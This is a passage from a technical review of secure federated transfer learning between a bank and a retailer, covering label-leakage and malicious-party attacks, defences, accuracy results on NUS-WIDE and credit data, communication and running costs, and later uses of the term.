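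Having more shared people than features does not guarantee that the labels are safe either. Each round gives B another 634 equations per neuron. The signals change whenever the networks do, so these equations contain new unknowns, but the labels behind them stay the same. A bank should treat its labels as exposed unless the shared people far outnumber B's features, and should test an attack on its own data before relying on a larger overlap.

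The count matters for the retailer too. When the alignment loss is the negative inner product, A's signal for an overlapping person contains $-\gamma u_i^B$, B's hidden representation of that person times a known constant. In the image test, A has 1,000 text features and the same 1,396 pairs, so A is closer to the limit than B.

Predictions leak less. In *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2020) showed that a party with the labels can recover a single unknown feature exactly from one logistic-regression score if it knows the whole trained model, including the weights for the other party's features. In FTL, however, A never sees B's network. A learns one combination of the entries in each customer's representation, and asking about the same customer again returns the same number.

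### Theorem 2: secret sharing

Theorem 2 is that the secret-sharing protocol is "information theoretically secure against at most one passive adversary". Information-theoretic security does not depend on any limit to the attacker's computing power. Enough computing power could break the encryption behind Theorem 1, but it would not help an attacker recover a secret from a single random share, because that share is compatible with every possible secret. A passive adversary is an honest-but-curious one. "At most one" means that the theorem applies only if A, B and the helper Carlos do not pool what they know.

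In the proof, Liu and colleagues state that the only information a party receives about private values is its share, but their algorithm reveals more. In every round, both parties publish their shares of the loss, so both can read the loss, and each party receives the missing share of its own gradient. In the prediction step, A recovers B's score. The theorem is right about the multiplication, but it doesn't rule out attacks that need only the gradients, because B receives the same gradients as under homomorphic encryption, apart from rounding.

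In a remark after the theorem, Liu and colleagues suggest saving work by always masking a given matrix with the same random matrix. Applying this to the hidden representations is unsafe because they change in every round.

Hu and colleagues mention that the parties could close the gap by keeping the gradients secret-shared throughout training, as Mohassel and Zhang do in SecureML. Neither party could then update its network alone, and the network would also have to run on shares. FTL would lose the practical advantage of ordinary local networks.

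### Parties that cheat

Both theorems assume that the parties follow the protocol. Liu and colleagues admit that a malicious A could submit an input that is zero in all but one position, and might then learn the corresponding entry of B's hidden representation. In the running example, a summary vector of (1, 0) would give a score of 0.5, the first entry of the customer's representation. They add that A still would not learn B's original features or weights, and that neither party would get correct results. But B would have no way of telling that the label is wrong, because it sees only a masked number and then the label.

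Hu and colleagues found that cheating also weakens the limit on batch size. In the HE protocol for logistic regression, a malicious party can hide extra values in the numbers it sends for decryption. With typical key sizes, this gives it at least 31 times as many equations as it should get. Liu, Zou and colleagues describe a different attack, in which a party without labels swaps encrypted messages between people during training. This teaches the model to assign a label the attacker chose to inputs with a certain pattern. The attacker may need only one known example of that label, and in some tests the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time while ordinary accuracy stayed high.

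Sharma and colleagues designed their malicious-security variant to prevent parties from tampering with the joint calculation. It uses SPDZ, a family of secret-sharing protocols in which every shared number has a check value. The check depends on a key that the parties hold only in shares, so a party that alters a number will almost certainly fail the check, and the protocol stops.

The variant still relies on honest local calculations, and Sharma and colleagues point out that protocols of this kind offer no protection when a party starts from false inputs. A faked summary vector is a false input, so the attack that Liu and colleagues acknowledge is still possible. Each party also learns its own gradient, and Sharma and colleagues suggest differential privacy for users who need to protect the gradients as well.

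Protecting against malicious parties adds little time to the calculation itself. One round on 500 samples took 1.4 seconds with this protection and 0.8 seconds without it, compared with 35 seconds for HE. The secret-sharing times exclude the offline phase, in which the parties prepare the triples. This phase took about one more second for honest-but-curious parties. For malicious parties, a single thread produced 8,856 triples per second, so preparing for the 16,000 multiplications in the alignment loss (500 people with 32 numbers each) would alone take 1.8 seconds. Sharma and colleagues report that secret sharing was still faster than HE with preparation included. However, they ran both parties on one computer, so the times exclude network delays, which matter more for secret sharing because its parties exchange messages for every batch of multiplications.

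### What the customer lists reveal

Yu, Han and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* that even private set intersection, the usual matching technique, hides only the customers that the parties do not share. Revealing the shared customers may be harmless for a bank and a supermarket, but if Party B is a clinic or a debt counsellor, the list itself is sensitive, whether the protocol uses HE or secret sharing.

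Under the FTL protocol, B also learns which of the overlapping people have a usable label, because it prepares separate messages for them. If the bank labels only loans that have run for a year, B finds out which of its customers have had a loan there that long.

Matching also makes the other leaks worse because, as Yu and colleagues point out, an insider can connect the values it sees in training to particular people. A retailer that recovers labels from its gradients therefore learns the names of people who defaulted.

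### Defences in 2025 and 2026

Liu, Zou and colleagues proposed a defence along with their attack. The party with the labels trains on disguised labels and translates the predictions back afterwards. Each disguised label is a mixture of several classes, because if the class names were simply swapped, B could undo the disguise for a whole class once it knew one true label. In their tests, the defence blocked the attack with less loss of accuracy than adding noise or dropping small gradient entries. It fails against an attacker who already has some labelled examples of every class. A shop that sells on credit might well have them, since it knows which of its own customers failed to pay.

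Later defences try to stop several known kinds of label inference at once. *LADSG* (2025), for example, combines disguised labels with substitute gradients. But new attacks keep appearing. *LEA* (2026) describes one that needs no labelled examples. It tries out possible assignments of labels and trains a simulated model on each. Adding noise to the gradients or compressing them did little against this attack. The paper's own defence, a table that maps the real labels to others, helped only "to some extent".

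In *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that many attacks succeed only because the features in standard test data happen to line up closely with the labels. When they gave the same data new labels that broke this link, the attacks did much worse or failed. They also found that moving three layers of the network from the parties without labels to the party with them reduced the attacks to random guessing, without adding overhead.

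FTL can't easily use this solution because A has no layers of its own above the hidden representations, only the translator function. Adding some would mean computing non-linear functions on encrypted or shared numbers, which FTL is designed to avoid. The attacks that Liu, Xu and colleagues tested also rely mainly on the hidden representations, so their results provide little evidence about attacks on gradients.

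Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2025) note in *Personalized Label Inference Attack in Federated Transfer Learning via Contrastive Meta Learning* that researchers have proposed few attacks to test the privacy of FTL. Their own attack targets a different design, in which a central server tries to infer the labels of participants who each fine-tune part of a model. Adding noise before encryption, as Hu and colleagues do, is probably the most practical defence for the two-party protocol, because it leaves the networks and the order of the messages unchanged.

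## Accuracy, running cost and later use

Adding noise to protect the labels reduces accuracy, so the bank and the retailer need to know how much accuracy FTL gains them before the noise is added. In the published tests, FTL is slightly more accurate than a simple model.

### Accuracy on photographs

Liu and colleagues measured accuracy on NUS-WIDE, a public collection of photographs from Flickr. Party A has the labels and the top 1,000 tags that users attached to the pictures. Party B has 634 numerical features of the pictures themselves, such as colour histograms. The collection has 81 labels. Liu and colleagues picked three of the most frequent (water, person and sky) and trained a separate model to tell each one from everything else.

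Liu, Yang and colleagues used 100 or 200 labelled training samples and repeated each test on three random splits of the data. For comparison, they trained three ordinary models without transfer: logistic regression, a support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes by the widest possible gap, and stacked autoencoders of the same shape as those in federated transfer learning (FTL).

The table shows weighted F1 scores for three of the six tests, taken from the expanded 2020 version, *A Secure Federated Transfer Learning Framework*. F1 combines the share of the model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and the weighted score averages F1 over the classes. A perfect model scores 1. The figure after each ± is the standard deviation over the three splits.

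| | Person, 100 samples | Person, 200 samples | Sky, 200 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTL, secret sharing | 0.703 ± 0.015 | 0.735 ± 0.004 | 0.724 ± 0.014 |
| FTL, HE | 0.697 ± 0.010 | 0.733 ± 0.009 | 0.718 ± 0.033 |
| FTL, exact logistic loss | 0.697 ± 0.020 | 0.735 ± 0.010 | 0.718 ± 0.024 |
| Logistic regression | 0.694 ± 0.026 | 0.720 ± 0.004 | 0.696 ± 0.026 |
| SVM | 0.619 ± 0.050 | 0.706 ± 0.023 | 0.680 ± 0.042 |
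| Autoencoders | 0.657 ± 0.030 | 0.707 ± 0.008 | 0.684 ± 0.056 |

Liu and colleagues write that FTL beat the ordinary models "significantly" under all conditions. Its lead over the SVM is sometimes wide, but logistic regression is the strongest of the three ordinary models. Across all six tests, the HE version beats logistic regression by between 0.003 (0.697 against 0.694) and 0.030 (0.702 against 0.672).

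Three splits are too few to establish gains of this size. If two models have the same standard deviation, their averages over three runs must differ by about 2.3 times that amount to pass the usual 5% significance test. For "sky" the standard deviations are around 0.03, so the HE version would have needed a gain of nearly 0.07, and it gained 0.022. Only one FTL score in the table passes against logistic regression, the secret-sharing one for "person" with 200 samples. (If every model ran on the same splits, comparing them split by split might be kinder to FTL, but Liu and colleagues report only averages.)

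Both protocols minimise the Taylor loss, so they should reach the same accuracy apart from rounding, but their scores differ by 0.002 to 0.006. This difference is another indication of the noise, and it is as large as some of the gains.

Liu and colleagues' other main claim, that FTL is as accurate as learning without privacy protection, has better support. In these three tests, the HE version comes within 0.002 of the same model trained unencrypted on the exact logistic loss. The approximation also held up when they used two-layer networks instead of one-layer ones. So the cryptography barely reduces accuracy. But this comparison is between FTL and its own unencrypted version. Liu and colleagues did not train a model on the tags and image features combined, so their results don't show how much accuracy a bank would lose by choosing FTL over a contract to pool the data.

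The overlap was also large. For each label, the parties shared half of all the samples in the category, and in the test of the Taylor loss they had 1,396 shared pairs but only 500 training samples. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of shared samples, yet even with this much overlap FTL was only slightly more accurate than logistic regression. With a few dozen shared customers it might well be no more accurate, so the 2018 version's advice to train an ordinary model as a check is worth following.

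### Accuracy on credit records

The 2020 version uses the credit-card file only to measure speed. An accuracy figure for that file comes from *Privacy-preserving Transfer Learning via Secure Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (Zhang, Chen and Wang, 2020), which compares a competing method with FTL. The paper reports the AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

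FTL scored 0.712 on the credit file, compared with 0.701 for a model trained only on the labelled party's data. On a census file used to predict income, the scores were 0.837 and 0.817. FTL therefore ranked one or two more pairs in a hundred correctly. Zhang and colleagues do not report the spread of their results or describe their settings for FTL, and they had little reason to tune a rival method carefully. Still, the gains are about as large as those on the photographs, and I expect a new user would see similar ones.

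### What a round costs

Under HE, most of the traffic consists of the matrices of products, with $d^2$ entries for each labelled shared person. Adding the $d$ entries of the representation itself, Liu and colleagues put the cost of a message at

$$n\,(d^2 + d)\,c,$$

where $n$ is the number of samples and $c$ the size of one encrypted number. A's message to B costs the same.

With $d = 64$, each person requires 4,160 encrypted numbers. In the Paillier scheme, a common form of additively homomorphic encryption, an encrypted number takes 256 bytes with a 1,024-bit key, so each person adds about 1 MB. A 2,048-bit key, the safer choice today, doubles this.

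For the photographs, with 500 labelled pairs and the shorter key, the formula gives 532 MB. It leaves out the vectors for the alignment loss, which add 23 MB for the 1,396 shared pairs. Each party would send about 555 MB per round, which takes about 45 seconds on a 100-megabit line. The two savings described earlier would reduce this to 32 MB for A, if it sends its matrix only once per round, and to about 297 MB for B, if it sends only half of each symmetric matrix. Halving $d$ cuts the matrices to a quarter of their size.

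To measure running time, Liu and colleagues used the credit-card data and varied one quantity at a time. The table lists the smallest and largest setting of each quantity, with the ratio calculated from their running times.

| Setting | HE (seconds) | Secret sharing (seconds) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d$ = 15 | 29.12 | 2.41 | 12 |
| $d$ = 40 | 101.02 | 3.04 | 33 |
| 5 features at B | 17.82 | 2.28 | 8 |
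| 30 features at B | 28.58 | 2.48 | 12 |
| 60 overlapping samples | 74.21 | 2.55 | 29 |
| 140 overlapping samples | 146.48 | 2.83 | 52 |

Secret sharing was 8 to 52 times faster than homomorphic encryption (HE), and the speed-up grew with the size of the problem. Each additional overlapping sample added about 0.9 seconds to the running time with HE and less than 0.004 seconds with secret sharing. Sharma and colleagues measured a speed-up in the same range.

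These times probably exclude preparing the Beaver triples, which happens before training, but Liu and colleagues do not say. By their count, computing the loss alone takes $3N_c + N_{AB}$ inner products of length $d$ per round. For the photographs that is 2,896 inner products, or about 185,000 multiplications, and the gradients need more.

Liu and colleagues do not state how many rounds a "training time" covers or what network connected the parties, so the ratios between their running times are more useful than the times in seconds. They also report that splitting the homomorphic encryption work into 20 parallel parts made it 100 times faster. Twenty workers would normally give at most a twentyfold gain, so something else in the program must have improved as well.

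The largest overlap in the timing table is 140 samples, about a tenth of the 1,396 pairs used to test the Taylor loss. A trial run at the expected overlap would help anyone planning a project estimate its running time.

### How much of the delay is encryption?

Jing, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the Performance of Federated Transfer Learning*, timed version 0.1 of FATE on Google's cloud. They trained logistic regression on 569 breast-cancer records, once with the records split between the parties (horizontal) and once with the features split (vertical). A third party, the arbiter, handed out the public keys and decrypted the results. For comparison, they trained the same kind of model without encryption, using distributed TensorFlow. Despite the paper's title, they did not run the protocol of Liu and colleagues.

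TensorFlow took 10 seconds, while FATE took 250 seconds for the horizontal model and 177 seconds for the vertical one. Jing and colleagues report these times as 24 and 17 times longer.

Encryption caused only a small part of this. The vertical model spent 17 of its 177 seconds sending data over the network and 160 on processing. Training took only 29 of those 160 seconds, and would have taken about 9 without encryption. The program spent most of the rest moving data between its Python and Java parts and copying it in memory. Using two and a half times as many processors cut the processing time by at most 12%, and using eight times the memory cut it by at most 16%. Jing and colleagues expected the developers to fix the main bottleneck soon, since it came from unoptimised code.

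Jing and colleagues' factors of 17 and 24 are a poor guide to FTL or to later versions of FATE. Their dataset was so small that fixed overheads dominated. FTL also sends thousands of encrypted numbers per labelled person, whereas vertical logistic regression needs only a few, so encryption and network traffic should take a much larger share of FTL's time. When they placed the parties on different continents, data transfer rose to about a third of the total time, even for their small model.

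Fewer software packages support vertical methods than horizontal ones. *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* compares four widely cited open-source packages and lists only two, Flower and FedML, as supporting data split by features. The other two, Substra and OpenFL, support only data split by person. The comparison did not include FATE, whose RSA module Liu and colleagues used to match the samples that their two parties shared.

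### Changing the alignment loss

The method that Zhang and colleagues tested against FTL keeps the translator function, the Taylor loss and homomorphic encryption, but replaces the alignment loss. FTL compares the two representations of each shared person. Zhang and colleagues instead use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the two parties' representations as groups:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \Big\lVert \frac{1}{N_S}\sum_{i=1}^{N_S} \phi(x_i^S) - \frac{1}{N_T}\sum_{j=1}^{N_T} \phi(x_j^T) \Big\rVert^2.$$

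Here $S$ is the party with labels, $T$ is the party without labels, and $\phi$ is a function that transforms each representation before the averaging. In the simplest case, $\phi$ leaves the representations unchanged, and the MMD is the distance between the two parties' average representations.

Suppose A's network represents two shared customers as (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6), and B's network produces the same two vectors but swaps the customers. The MMD is zero because the two sets of vectors are identical, even though neither customer's vectors match. FTL's alignment loss would be higher than if the vectors were matched correctly. However, the MMD can be computed without knowing which customers correspond, so in principle it could also use customers that the parties do not share. Zhang and colleagues' training formula still sums over the shared samples only.

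The encrypted versions of Zhang and colleagues' method reached an AUC of 0.721 to 0.725 on the credit file, against 0.712 for FTL, and 0.845 to 0.859 on the census file, against 0.837. The best version uses a Gaussian kernel, a measure of similarity that falls off quickly with distance. The kernel contains an exponential, which they again replace with a quadratic approximation. On the credit file, this version's AUC was up to 0.018 lower than that of its unencrypted form, a larger difference than its lead over FTL. Zhang and colleagues call their method secure but offer neither a security proof nor a test against an attack, so a bank using it would take on unknown risks for a gain of about one point of AUC.

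### When other sites' data help

Li, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Transfer Learning with Differential Privacy*, address when transfer helps and how to limit leakage with a formal guarantee, two matters that Liu and colleagues left to experiment. Their setting is different. One target site is trying to estimate a quantity, and several source sites hold the same kind of data about other people. Each site adds noise to everything it sends, so that changing one person's record would barely alter the probability of any message. As before, a smaller ε means more noise.

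For estimating an average, they work out the smallest error that any method can guarantee, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. A target site with $n_0$ records that works alone has an error of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_0}} + \frac{1}{n_0\,\varepsilon}.$$

With help from the similar source sites, the error is about

$$h + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_k \min(n_k,\; n_k^2\varepsilon^2)}},$$

where $h$ is the largest difference between the target's true average and that of a similar source, and the sum covers the target and those sources.

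If a target has 100 records, ten sources have 1,000 each, and ε = 1, the target's error on its own is about 0.11. With the sources, the second term falls to 0.01, so the total error is 0.06 if $h$ is 0.05, but 0.21 if $h$ is 0.2. In the second case, the target does better without the sources. Adding records at the sources cannot compensate for a large $h$, because it does not reduce $h$.

"Secure Federated Transfer Learning" has no such formula for the bank and the retailer. The two parties hold different features, so they have no common quantity whose two values could be subtracted.

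### A term with several meanings

Work on "federated transfer learning" now commonly uses Li and colleagues' setting, in which many sites hold data with matching columns. Even Qiang Yang's own students moved in this direction. *Federated transfer learning under heterogeneous data* (2022), a thesis that Yang co-supervised at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, applies the term to three scenarios in which the participants' data differ. Guo and colleagues use the term even more broadly.

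Lixin Fan, Qiang Yang and co-authors (2025) later proposed FedCoT, which trains small language models on step-by-step reasoning from a large one while protecting the clients' data. As in "Secure Federated Transfer Learning", knowledge passes from a party with more of it to one with less, but in FedCoT the large model runs on a powerful server, and the aim is to give clients a model small enough for them to run.

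Zhao and colleagues use "FTL" in two very different senses in their paper on attacking it. They introduce it with the usual example of banks and superstores in different regions that share few customers and few features. But the system they attack has a central server and many clients that all classify the same kind of pictures.

In that system, each client keeps the last layer of its network, which assigns the labels, and shares the layers below it, called the "body". In each round, the server sends out a common body. The client first adjusts its private last layer with the body held fixed, then adjusts the body with the last layer fixed, and returns the new body. The server then averages the returned bodies for the next round.

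The server never receives the last layer, but the body adapts to that layer and so retains some information about the client's labels. In Zhao and colleagues' attack, the server follows the rules but has some pictures of its own and true labels for a few of the client's. It runs pictures through the client's body, records the output of every layer, and trains a second model to predict labels from these outputs. With labels for 5% of the samples, the attack succeeded 77.5% of the time on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Also training the attacker to separate what is particular to the client from what all clients share raised the figure to 79.1%.

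Those results are for clients whose pictures come mostly from a few classes. Always guessing a client's most common class would be right much more often than one time in ten, so the attack's real advantage is smaller than it looks. The attack does not apply to the two-party protocol, because no server collects networks and A and B never send each other any layers.
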